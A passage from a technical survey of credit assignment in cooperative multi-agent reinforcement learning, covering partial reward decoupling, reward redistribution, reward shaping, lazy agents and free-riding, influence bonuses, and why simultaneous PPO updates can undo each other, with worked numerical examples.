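This kind of critic is biased because most team rewards are not sums of per-agent terms. Wang and colleagues prove that, once fully trained, it still ranks each agent's actions correctly by their average value given how the teammates behave, and that small enough policy updates then improve the team's return. Their proof assumes a table of values instead of neural networks. In their experiments, the method outperformed other policy-gradient and value-based methods on StarCraft and particle tasks. It also reuses old experience and has no PPO clipping,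 so the results do not show how well $A_i$ would work inside MAPPO.

With a non-linear mix, the terms no longer cancel. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) compares DOP's weighted sum with a non-linear mix trained with a central gradient. Under the weighted sum, one agent's poor behaviour doesn't affect its teammates' updates, but under the non-linear mix it can lower the value that all the agents learn from.

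Some methods split the critic's value among the agents but do not give each agent its own credit. *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics* (Su, Adams and Beling, 2020) splits the value of the state, $V_{tot}$, into a sum or monotonic mix of local values. The policies learn from the temporal-difference residual of $V_{tot}$, which is the same for every agent. The method had a higher median win rate on StarCraft than other actor-critic methods, and it would be easy to add to MAPPO. However, any gain comes only from predicting the team's result better.

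### Partial reward decoupling

Many simulators compute a reward for each agent and then add them up. MAPPO credits every agent with the whole sum, including rewards it could not have influenced. Partial reward decoupling (PRD) still trains the team to maximise the sum, but it credits each agent only with the rewards of its relevant set, which consists of the agents whose expected future reward depends on its action in the current state. The rewards of agents outside this set do not affect the agent's average gradient, but they add to its noise, which grows with the size of the team.

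*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) introduced the method for a plain actor-critic algorithm. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues built it into MAPPO, where each update works as follows:

1. An attention critic predicts each agent's own future reward from all agents' states and actions. For agent $j$, it first uses the states to compute a weight $w_{ji}$ for every teammate $i$. It multiplies an encoding of each teammate's state and action by that weight, adds up the results and combines them with agent $j$'s own state and action. If $w_{ji}$ is zero, agent $i$'s action cannot affect the prediction for agent $j$.
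2. The algorithm puts agent $j$ into agent $i$'s relevant set $R_i$ if $w_{ji}$ is above a small threshold. It needs a threshold because these weights get close to zero but never reach it. Each agent has a weight of 1 for itself.
3. A second critic, $V_i$, predicts the total future reward of the relevant set. Its input includes the teammates' actions but not agent $i$'s own action, so it can serve as a baseline.
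4. The algorithm computes a separate residual for each agent:

$$\delta_{i,t} = \sum_{j \in R_i(s_t)} r_t^{(j)} + \gamma V_i(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}^{-i}) - V_i(s_t, a_t^{-i})$$

Here $r_t^{(j)}$ is agent $j$'s reward and $a_t^{-i}$ are the actions of all agents except $i$. Generalised advantage estimation combines the residuals into $\hat{A}_{i,t}$, which replaces the shared advantage in PPO's clipped objective. The original method evaluated its critic for every pair of agents, up to 576 times for 24 agents. The second critic reduces this to 24 evaluations.

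A soft version of PRD drops the threshold and multiplies each reward by its attention weight, giving $\sum_j w_{ji}\, r_t^{(j)}$. Suppose an agent earns 2, a teammate with a weight of 0.4 earns 3, and a teammate with a weight of 0.02 loses 5. MAPPO uses the total, 0. PRD with a threshold of 0.1 uses 2 + 3 = 5. The soft version uses 2 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 3.1.

The soft version avoids an abrupt cut-off, but it changes the agent's objective. An attention weight of 0.4 measures how strongly the critic uses a teammate's action, which is no reason to count that teammate's reward at 40%. Since an agent's own reward always counts in full, the weighting also makes agents favor their own rewards somewhat more than the team's objective requires.

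Both versions can mishandle delayed effects. The formula recomputes the relevant set at each step, but credit for an action should account for every agent that action affected. Suppose an agent permanently opens a door and a teammate later earns a reward of 10 behind it. Once the door is open, the agent's actions may no longer affect the teammate, who then drops out of the relevant set. The later rewards and predictions then exclude the 10, so the agent gets no credit for opening the door. Tasks with this structure need a check that helpful early actions get positive advantages.

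### When there is only one shared reward

For teams without individual rewards, Kapoor and colleagues first split the shared return and then apply PRD to the parts. They train an attention critic to predict the shared return, then average the attention weights that all agents give to agent $j$'s action. Agent $j$'s part is proportional to this average, and the parts add up to the shared return.

This split is a heuristic, and Kapoor and colleagues describe the average weight that way. Suppose the team's return is 10 and three agents have average weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agents then receive 5, 3 and 2. The weights in PRD's critic depend on the states, not the actions. If the shared version works the same way, the first agent receives half the return whether it acted well or badly. If the return is −10, it receives −5 even if its action prevented a worse defeat. The weights measure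 how much attention an agent attracts, not how much it contributed. Each agent's part of the return also still varies with its teammates' luck.

### How well PRD works

Kapoor and colleagues tested PRD on seven tasks with five random seeds each, and searched over settings for every algorithm:

- collision avoidance, in which 24 agents form three groups of eight and lose reward only for hitting members of their own group
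- pursuit, in which eight agents must surround 30 moving targets in pairs
- pressure plate, in which six agents hold doors open for each other
- foraging for food items that may need several agents to collect
- three battles in a lightweight version of StarCraft, with 5, 10 and 8 agents.

The experiments compared versions of PRD with MAPPO, HAPPO, COMA, QMIX, MAPPO with a different attention critic, MAPPO with an earlier form of PRD, and LICA, which trains policies through a central critic without explicitly dividing the reward. Soft PRD generally did best, except on the pressure-plate task, where QMIX beat it. The hard and shared-reward versions also did consistently well, so the heuristic split can work in practice despite its weak justification.

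In the collision task, agents in different groups cannot affect each other's rewards, so the relevant sets can be checked directly. Over 5,000 episodes, the trained critic on average gave substantial attention to members of an agent's own group and almost none to other agents. PRD should work best on this kind of task.

To measure gradient noise, Kapoor and colleagues saved a policy every 1,000 episodes during PRD training. With each saved policy, they collected 100 independent batches, computed the MAPPO and PRD gradients for each batch, and summed each method's gradient variance over all the network's weights. On the three tasks they report, MAPPO's variance had large spikes that PRD mostly avoided. Both methods used data from the same policies, so the difference comes from the objectives and not from one team having learned faster. But a method that counts fewer rewards can also produce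 smaller gradients, so PRD's lower variance may be partly due to their scale. Dividing the noise by the size of the average gradient would have made the test more informative.

PRD helps little when every agent affects all the others. The relevant set then contains the whole team, and the method becomes MAPPO with a baseline that accounts for teammates' actions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A quick first test for this is to train the attention critic on data from an existing MAPPO run and count how many weights are close to zero.

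### Learning to spread a late reward

If the team receives a single reward at the end of a long episode, the algorithm must divide it over time as well as among agents. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, train a model for this and pass its output to MAPPO. The reward for agent $i$ at step $t$ is

$$r_{i,t} = w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\; w^{\text{time}}_{t}\; R_{\text{episode}}$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step. The model is trained to predict the episode's reward as a sum of parts, so, as in VDN, the contributions don't need labels. Its input includes the end of the episode, so it can assign credit to an early action based on what followed. It is also trained to predict each agent's action from its internal representation, which is meant to help it connect actions with their effects.

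Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three football and three StarCraft-like scenarios, withholding all rewards until the end. TAR² earned more reward than splitting it equally over agents and steps, and more than two earlier learned methods, AREL and STAS. In football it matched or beat MAPPO trained on the original step-by-step rewards. Removing the normalisation, the information about the final outcome or the action-prediction task slowed learning or made it less steady. The researchers report reward but not win rate, so the results don't directly show how many more games the teams won.

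The TAR² paper also claims to prove that the new rewards leave the best policies unchanged. This is doubtful, because an agent's total share depends on how the model divides the reward. Suppose one outcome earns the team 10, of which the model assigns 2 to a particular agent, and another earns the team 8, of which it assigns 5 to the same agent. The theory adds each agent's share to the team reward, so this agent receives 12 for the first outcome and 13 for the second, and prefers the one that is worse for the team. TAR² is better regarded as a promising way to speed up learning, and its results should be judged by the original team reward.

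### Hand-designed individual rewards

A developer who knows the task can also write individual rewards by hand. Adding these to the team reward is a form of reward shaping. The established way to do this safely starts from a potential $\Phi_i(s)$, a number that says how promising state $s$ is for agent $i$. The agent receives the extra reward

$$F_i(s, s') = \gamma \Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

when the state changes from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is $\gamma^T \Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0)$. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the extra reward cannot make one policy better than another.

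Suppose a robot has to reach a pressure plate, and its potential is minus its distance from the plate, with no discount. A step towards the plate adds 1 to its reward and a step away subtracts 1, so walking back and forth adds nothing overall. If the developer instead gave +1 for every step forward and no penalty for stepping back, the robot could get more reward by pacing than by finishing the task.

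In a team, the guarantee concerns equilibria, which are joint policies that no agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour. As Kapoor and colleagues recount, Devlin, Kudenko and other researchers proved in 2011 that potential-based rewards leave the set of equilibria unchanged, and that other extra rewards may change it. The best joint policy for the team reward therefore stays an equilibrium, but so do worse ones, such as the pair of actions with a reward of 7 in the climbing game. Shaping can also lead the team to learn a different equilibrium, which may be better or worse.

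Potentials can include counterfactual reasoning. Ayvaz and colleagues based a potential on the reward the other road users would earn if one of them disappeared. Their agents caused considerably more crashes with the self-driving car than agents trained on purely local or purely shared rewards. Their formula has the opposite sign, $\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$. This is harmless with their potential, which is negative, but the formula would punish progress if used with the robot's potential above.

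Individual rewards that do not come from a potential function can make agents selfish. A football-playing agent rewarded only for its own goals has no reason to pass. Kapoor and colleagues warn that rewarding each agent for its own contribution can discourage cooperation in tasks that require teamwork. PRD partly avoids this problem because each agent still learns from the rewards of every agent it affects. If agents need a hand-written bonus to start learning, the developer can reduce it to zero during training and check that the original team reward does not fall.

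### Sharing rewards in smaller groups

A simpler option is to let agents share rewards only within small groups. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, study how group size affects learning when each member receives the group's average reward:

$$r_i^{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in \text{group}} r_j$$

Sharing rewards helps agents learn jobs that earn nothing directly. In the simplest example, an agent must visit one place to switch on a reward that others collect elsewhere. An agent on its own gets nothing at the moment it flips the switch. With more teammates, one of them is more likely to be collecting a reward at that moment, which makes the visit look worthwhile.

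Radke and colleagues prove that, as the group grows further, the average reward converges to the mean reward whatever a single agent does, so the information it carries about that agent's actions falls to zero. In PPO, standardising the advantages undoes the division by $n$ but does not remove the growing noise from random variation in teammates' rewards.

The experiments found the best results with small groups:

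| Environment | Algorithm and runs | Best group size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four places, one of which switches on a reward | Tabular Q-learning, 50 runs | 2 | 25.2% of the best possible reward with one agent, 66.5% with two, then a decline |
| Cleanup, where agents must clean a river so that apples grow | PPO, 10 runs | 2 or 4 | Half the agents cleaned and half picked apples; in a group of six, cleaners duplicated each other's work |
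| Neural MMO, where agents need both food and water | PPO, 8 runs | 2 to 4 | A single agent failed, and groups of more than four did progressively worse |

These results do not show that dividing an existing team into groups would help. The first two environments had only one group, so a larger group also meant more agents competing for the same space and apples. The reward is also an average per member, so six agents may score lower than four agents and still collect more apples in total.

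Small groups are most promising where the groups hardly affect each other, as in the collision task with its three separate groups. If the groups interact, each has an incentive to raise its own reward even when this lowers the others', for example by taking all the apples and leaving the cleaning to someone else. A fair test keeps the number of agents and the environment fixed, changes only who shares rewards with whom, and compares the population's total reward.

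## Why one agent ends up doing most of the work

When a team trains on one shared reward, one agent can end up doing nearly everything while another does nearly nothing. Researchers call the second one a lazy agent. It may not yet be skilled enough to help, its help may hardly matter, or it may be avoiding a penalty for acting. Sometimes the team does best with one agent idle. Each case calls for a different response, and the most direct one, rewarding agents for being active, makes things worse when the team is better off with an idle agent.

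### Where the term comes from

Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the term in 2017 in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, the paper that proposed VDN. They illustrate it with a football team of two learning players whose shared reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to much worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. Sunehag and colleagues credit this observation to Matthew Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis.

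Their experiments used three games for two agents on a grid. Each agent saw only two squares to either side and four squares ahead.

- In Fetch, the agents collect items on the far side of the map for 3 points and bring them back for another 5. They do best by taking turns, so that one reaches the pick-up point as the other returns to base.
- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends and must change places, with a point for each arrival. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out.
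- In Checkers, one agent earns the team 10 for each apple and loses it 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The second agent should clear a path through the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate.

The seven tasks included three maps each of Fetch and Switch. The researchers ran nine architectures ten times each: one with independent agents, two with a central controller, and six versions of VDN that differed in whether the agents shared weights, received role labels or exchanged information.

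Laziness appeared in two of these set-ups. The first was the central controller that chose a joint action for both agents. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the paper, reports that this controller left only one agent active on several tasks. Once one agent had a useful policy, the other's exploration interfered with that agent and lowered the team reward. The second set-up was VDN with separate networks, on the Fetch map with a single corridor. A likely reason is that a clumsy second agent can block the only route.

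Poor credit assignment between agents cannot fully explain these results, because the central controller is a single learner and VDN already gives each agent its own part of the value. The 2017 paper attributes laziness to partial observability, but the football example would work just as well if both players could see the whole pitch. The paper also reports team scores without measuring how much work each agent did in the lazy runs.

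### Other uses of the word

Later papers use "lazy" more loosely, so one that claims to fix laziness may be addressing any of several problems. Ayvaz and colleagues use the term for agents that behave badly but receive positive rewards because their teammates behave well (spurious reward), though such agents may be very active. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe complacency in agents that cannot work out their own contribution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats lazy agents and free-riders as the same thing, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, apply the term to language models.

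### What is known about PPO

All the agents in the 2017 experiments used deep Q-learning, so the results do not by themselves show that PPO has the same problem. A Q-learning agent takes the action it estimates to be best, apart from occasional random moves, so it can abandon an action as soon as idling looks slightly better. PPO lowers the action's probability gradually, which gives the agent more time to practise it. But a PPO policy can stop trying an action almost completely, while the random moves in Q-learning can continue throughout training.

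The most direct PPO evidence comes from *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), which trained two IPPO agents in a simple version of Overcooked. In all 30 runs, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. But each agent also received a penalty for its own movements that its partner didn't share, so this was free-riding rather than the football problem.

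In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, the reward affected how agents divided the work. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained six PPO agents to play it. When each agent was rewarded only for the apples it picked itself, five agents relied on a single cleaner in the run the paper shows. When all six shared one reward, four usually cleaned and two picked, so none were idle.

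There is also evidence that PPO teams can share work well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites IPPO's results on StarCraft and a game of hide-and-seek in which agents with shared weights and a team reward learned to divide the work. However, a high win rate does not prove that every agent contributed.

None of these experiments tests whether a PPO agent with a purely shared reward stops trying because its early attempts lower that reward, but the policy gradient implies that this can happen.

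### A beginner whose help does harm

Suppose a competent agent earns the team 10 on its own. A novice can either stay idle or try to help. If its help succeeds, the team earns 20, and if it fails, the team earns 7. With a success rate of $p$, helping gives an average reward of

$$20p + 7(1-p) = 7 + 13p$$

Helping earns more on average than idling, which earns 10, only if the novice's success rate $p$ is above 3/13, or about 23%. At a success rate of 10%, helping earns 8.3 on average. If the novice helps half the time, the overall average is 9.15, so helping has an advantage of −0.85 and idling an advantage of +0.85. PPO therefore makes the novice help less, even though the team would earn 20 if both agents were skilled.

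Idling also stops the novice from improving. If it helps with probability $h$, the team's average reward is

$$J = 10 + h(13p - 3)$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $13h$, so the less often the novice helps, the weaker the training signal for getting better at helping. If it never helps, the signal is zero. The outcome depends on whether its skill passes 23% before it almost stops trying to help.

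The table uses a simple model to show how much starting skill matters. One weight sets the log-odds of helping, and another sets the log-odds of success. Both follow the exact gradient at the same learning rate, and the novice starts by helping half the time.

| Success rate at the start | Lowest rate of helping before it recovers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 3% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0.04% |

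With exact gradients, the novice always recovers eventually, but PPO estimates the gradient from samples. At a helping rate of 0.04%, a batch of 3,200 steps contains about one attempt, which will probably fail. A novice that starts at 10% has a good chance of learning, while one that starts at 2% may stay idle for the rest of the run.

A counterfactual baseline does not solve this problem, because helping really is worse than idling at the novice's current skill. The novice needs practice that does not depend on the team's immediate reward. It could train alone or on an easier version of the task first, and a stronger randomness bonus would keep it trying to help for longer. Optimistic updates, which replace negative advantages with zero, may also help. If helping succeeds 10% of the time, its average advantage becomes 0.1 × 10.85 ≈ 1.09, compared with 0.85 for idling.

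### A partner who rarely fails

An agent can also idle because its effort hardly changes the team's reward. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents succeeds, and one of them succeeds 90% of the time. Even if the other always succeeds when it tries, its effort raises the average reward only from 0.9 to 1.

The gradient still pushes the second agent towards effort, but the signal is weak. If the second agent tries half the time, the average reward is 0.95. When it idles, its partner succeeds nine times out of ten, and idling then gets an advantage of +0.05. Idling gets a negative advantage, −0.95, only when the partner fails. On average, the second agent idles while its partner fails once in 20 steps.

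For a policy with a single weight, averaging the gradient over about 18 steps reduces the noise to the size of the signal. If the partner improves to 99%, the average needs about 198 steps. As one agent gets better, the other has less to gain from learning and needs more data to detect that gain.

Radke and colleagues measure this kind of problem by how much information an agent's action carries about its return. They use the KL divergence to compare the distribution of returns after a particular action with the distribution of returns across all the agent's actions. In this example, the second agent's choice would carry 1 bit if its partner always failed, but it carries about 0.05 bits when its partner succeeds 90% of the time.

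The team loses at most 0.1 here, so the idleness may not be worth fixing. It matters more if the partner could break down or if the idle agent will later work with less reliable partners. In those cases, the developer can sometimes disable the stronger agent during training so that the idle one has to learn the task.

### Free-riding and private costs

Free-riding means contributing little because the whole team shares the benefit of an agent's effort but only that agent bears the burden. An agent whose only reward is the team reward has no incentive to free-ride, because withholding useful effort lowers its own reward too. Du and colleagues accordingly discuss free-riders under mixed-motive games, in which agents have individual rewards that can conflict.

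In the example with the 90% partner, suppose the second agent receives an effort penalty of 0.15 when it works. It gains only 0.1 from the higher chance of success, so it is better off idling. But its partner also gains 0.1. Their combined gain of 0.2 exceeds the penalty, so the pair would be better off if the second agent worked. If the penalty were above 0.2, idling would be best for the pair.

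In the Overcooked experiment, both agents earned 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot. Each agent individually lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. Similar penalties can enter a real project unnoticed, for example as an energy penalty for each robot. Calling the reward "shared" is then misleading, because part of it is individual.

The simplest solution is to share the effort penalties. If both agents receive the average of their total rewards, the second agent gains 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025 by working. However, each agent's reward then also varies with its teammate's penalties, which adds noise.

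*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* proposes a different remedy, SRPO, which trains each agent to do well even if its partner departs from usual behaviour in plausible but harmful ways. An agent that prepares for a partner with a success rate of only 50% gains 0.5 from its own effort, well above the 0.15 penalty for making it. In Overcooked, both SRPO agents contributed. A parameter $\tau$ controls the strength of the effect, and at $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary IPPO. At low values one agent still free-rode, but at higher values free-riding disappeared and agents worked better with partners from other training runs. Results were similar in a game of tag and a simulated warehouse.

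SRPO makes agents do extra work to guard against failures that may never happen. If the partner is reliable and effort is heavily penalized, some of this work is wasted.

### When an idle agent is the right result

If a second worker would only get in the way, the team should leave one agent idle. In the earlier button example, one press earned the team 0.9 and two presses earned 0.8, so the best policy has one agent press and the other do nothing. Effort has a negative advantage for the second agent, as it does for the novice. The novice would become useful with practice, but practice can't make a second press worthwhile.

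Unequal work can also be sensible specialisation. In Radke and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the highest rewards came from populations in which two agents cleaned the river and four picked apples. Counting only one of these jobs would make the agents doing the other look lazy. These populations consisted of two teams of three or three teams of two, with rewards shared within each team. When all six agents shared one reward, there were usually four cleaners and the agents earned less, so the extra cleaning was a sign of worse coordination.

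The same results show that specialisation and free-riding can occur together. With three teams of two, one team could leave the cleaning to the other two. Total reward was about as high as with two teams of three, but the agents shared it less equally. This is a problem if the developer cares about each team's reward and not only about the total.

### Sharing weights and labelling roles

Shared weights most directly address the novice problem. Agents with one network learn from each other's experience, so one cannot easily become competent while another remains a complete beginner. Sunehag and colleagues call the resulting property agent invariance, meaning that if the agents swap observations, they also swap actions.

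In the 2017 experiments, sharing weights helped most on the Fetch map with one corridor, where VDN agents with separate networks had become lazy. Agents with shared weights and a role label identifying each agent learned this task perfectly. The label also improved results in Switch, where identical agents that meet in a corridor may both advance or both retreat.

Sharing caused problems in Checkers because one agent's rewards were ten times larger than the other's, and a single network had to represent both scales. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports the same limit with PPO. A team with several types of agent did poorly with a shared policy, both in training and with unfamiliar teammates, while IPPO did well in both. The paper suggests that one policy struggled to handle the different types.

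Sharing weights also does not remove the penalties each agent bears individually, so two equally skilled agents can each still gain by leaving the work to the other. If a second worker would add nothing, sharing weights gives the idle agent a skill the team does not need.

### Paying agents for their influence

If a less skilled agent stops attempting the task because its attempts lower the shared reward, the developer can add an intrinsic reward for having an effect. The training algorithm generates this reward in addition to the one for the task.

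One type rewards an agent for changing its teammates' behaviour, and another rewards it for changing the environment. Both are meant to help when the team reward is so rare that random exploration hardly ever finds it. In a typical test, from *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021), two agents earn 1,000 if they push a box to the wall of a 15-by-15 room within 300 steps, but the box moves only when both push in the same direction at once. The pair can't succeed if either agent is idle, and neither agent learns anything from pushing alone. However, rewarding influence on teammates can also reward an agent for getting in their way, since that changes their behaviour too.

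*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAIES, a method that rewards agents for influencing the environment. The paper defines an agent as fully lazy if its actions have no causal effect on external states, such as the enemies in a battle or the ball in football. To estimate this effect, LAIES learns a model that predicts the next external state from the current state and the agents' actions. It can then compare the prediction for the action an agent took with predictions for actions it could have taken.

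LAIES turns this comparison into two "diligence" rewards, one for an agent's individual effect and one for collaborative effects. Liu and colleagues report the best results at the time on several tasks, including versions of StarCraft and Google Research Football with sparse rewards. Park, Lee and Han (2025) later tested LAIES in *Center of Gravity-Guided Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It was competitive on some StarCraft maps but performed poorly on corridor and 27m_vs_30m. They ran it on top of QMIX, so their results do not show how it would work with PPO.

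The definition can also misclassify useful agents. A defender that blocks a path by standing still may have no visible effect on the enemy. A medic that heals teammates changes the state of its own side, which LAIES does not count as external.

In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) use penalties instead. They test whether each agent had a causal role in the team reward and penalize those that did not. This is closer to the real goal than rewarding any change in the environment, but it still penalizes an agent that is right to stay idle.

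### Activity that achieves nothing

Park and colleagues' experiments show how a reward for influence can produce activity without success. Two agents share a room with two boxes and earn 100 if either box reaches a wall in time. A box moves one square when one agent pushes it and two squares when both do, so they must work on the same box to finish in time. The reward for influence on feature $d$ of the state, such as a box's position, is

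$$I^d = \sum_i \Big( |\hat s^{\,d}_{t+1}(a) - s^d_t| - \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\,|\hat s^{\,d}_{t+1}(a_{-i}, b) - s^d_t|\,\big] \Big)$$

Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next state that a learned model predicts, and $b$ is a random action that replaces agent $i$'s real one. The formula measures how much more the feature changes than it would if agent $i$ acted at random.

Suppose each agent has five actions, and only one of them pushes the box beside it. If both agents push the same box, it moves two squares. If one of them acted randomly instead, the box would move 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 squares on average, so each agent's push adds 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If they push different boxes, each box moves one square instead of an expected 0.2, so the total is also 1.6. The agents get the same bonus whether they cooperate or work separately, but only cooperation solves the task.

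As this suggests, QMIX agents with this bonus moved the boxes more often but kept switching between them and still failed. Park and colleagues then multiplied the bonus for each feature by a running record of how much the team had recently influenced it. Continuing with the same box now earned more reward than switching, and the agents learned to succeed.

The full method, FIM, also chooses which features to reward. It picks those that rarely change under random actions, such as enemy health in StarCraft or the goalkeeper's position in football, although a feature that is hard to change doesn't necessarily matter. In tests with five seeds per task, FIM had the highest success rates on eight StarCraft maps and eight football scenarios with sparse rewards. Park and colleagues tuned FIM's settings and ran the competing methods from their original authors' code, which may have favoured FIM.

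The size of the bonus is another risk. When Park and colleagues made it too small, the agents learned little, and when they made it too large, the agents pursued the bonus and neglected the task. The right size depends on why an agent is idle:

- The novice with a 10% success rate loses 1.7 on average by helping, so a bonus of 2 per attempt would keep it practising. Once its success rate passes 23%, it no longer needs the bonus.
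- The free-rider loses 0.05 by working, so a bonus of 0.06 would be enough.
- In the button example, any bonus above 0.1 makes the second agent press as well, and the team earns less.

An agent can also exploit a bonus for the amount of change by pushing a box back and forth, earning the bonus each time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes language-model systems with a similar problem. Their training rewards parallel activity, so they create sub-agents that have no useful work to do.

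One safeguard is to phase the bonus out, as with hand-written rewards, and another is to train the final policy without it. *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses rewards for individual contributions to train separate exploration policies. These policies help collect useful experience and can use global information, but the agents do not need them after training. The method learned faster and reached higher win rates than existing methods in football and StarCraft with sparse rewards.

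Using a separate policy to collect data is harder with PPO, which learns from data produced by its current policy. If a different policy collects the data, the probability ratios can start far from 1, and clipping then removes the gradient from many samples. A temporary bonus is easier to add. The developer should log it separately from the team reward, since a rise in the combined total might only mean that the agents have become busier.

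## Why agents undo each other's progress, and how to order their updates

Two agents can each make a change that would help the team on its own, yet leave the team no better off when both change at once. Each agent bases its update on data collected while its teammate was following its old policy, so the data is out of date once both have updated. The remedies either limit how much the team's joint policy can change in one update, or update the agents in turn so that each can respond to the new policies of those before it.

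### A game in which exactly one agent should act

Suppose a team of two earns 1 if exactly one agent acts and 0 otherwise, like two robots at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. If the agents act with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is

$$J = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2$$

Agent 1's gradient is $1 - 2p_2$ and agent 2's is $1 - 2p_1$, so each agent should act less often if its partner acts more than half the time. In the table, both agents start with a 0.6 probability of acting and use a step size of 1, with probabilities cut off at 0 and 1. In the alternating version, only one agent changes in each row.

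| Update | Simultaneous: $p_1$, $p_2$ | Expected reward | Alternating: $p_1$, $p_2$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0, 1 | 1.00 |

Agents that update simultaneously repeat this cycle forever. In the first update, the reward would rise by 0.04 if only one agent dropped from 0.6 to 0.4. When both drop, the two gains add up to 0.08, but the product term $-2p_1p_2$ contributes a further −0.08, so the reward doesn't change.

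That interaction shrinks faster than the gains as the steps get shorter. With a step size of 0.1, each agent moves by 0.02, the two gains add up to 0.008, and the interaction takes away only 0.0008. Together, the agents' gradients are the true gradient of the team's reward. Simultaneous updates therefore increase that reward if the steps are small enough, but agents undo each other's progress when they move too far on old information.

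The endless cycle also requires the two agents to be exactly alike. If they start at 0.61 and 0.59, the difference triples with every simultaneous update, and the fourth update takes them to the best solution. Sampling noise will usually separate two agents with their own networks in the same way, but it cannot separate agents that share a network, receive the same input and have no role label. Those agents' expected reward cannot exceed 0.5, as in the earlier game that rewarded two agents for choosing different actions.

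This ceiling gets much lower in larger teams. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that in a game where the first half of the team must choose one action and the second half another, agents with identical policies can earn at most $2/2^n$ of the best reward with $n$ agents, or about 0.2% with ten. Giving each agent a role label removes the ceiling.

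PPO's clipping makes the jumps smaller but doesn't stop them. Suppose the two identical agents use exact advantages, a clipping range of 0.2 and enough passes over each batch to reach the maximum of the clipped objective. Their probability of acting goes from 0.60 to 0.52, then 0.42, 0.51 and 0.41, and it keeps jumping around between 0.4 and 0.6. Fewer passes would make each jump smaller, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that many passes over a batch harm MAPPO's performance on hard maps.

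Simultaneous updates can also make a team worse. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, each agent picks a random number around its own mean, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Each update is limited to a KL divergence of 0.5, which lets each mean move by 1. Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive, and agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because its partner's is negative. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.19, but together they lower it to −0.56. If agent 2 waits for agent 1's update, it raises its mean to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

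Researchers have seen the same difference outside PPO. In *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) model a patient and a rehabilitation robot that adapt to each other. They report that in their earlier work, simultaneous policy changes were more likely to oscillate than alternating ones.

### Why clipping each agent does not protect the team

PPO clips each agent's probability ratio separately, but how misleading old data becomes depends on how much the whole team's joint policy has changed. Since the agents choose independently, the probability ratio of a joint action is the product of their individual ratios. If ten agents each raise the probability of a sampled action by a factor of 1.2, the joint action becomes $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as likely. If each agent's ratio is 0.8 instead, the joint ratio falls to about 0.11. A shared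 advantage tends to move the ratios in the same direction, because one good result pushes up the probabilities of all ten sampled actions. To keep the joint ratio below 1.2, each agent's ratio would have to stay below about 1.018.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, analyse this for IPPO and MAPPO. The proof that single-agent updates of limited size improve the policy assumes a fixed environment. Teammates' updates change the environment, so the proof no longer applies. Sun and colleagues split that change into one contribution per agent and derive a new lower bound on the improvement for agent $k$:

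$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

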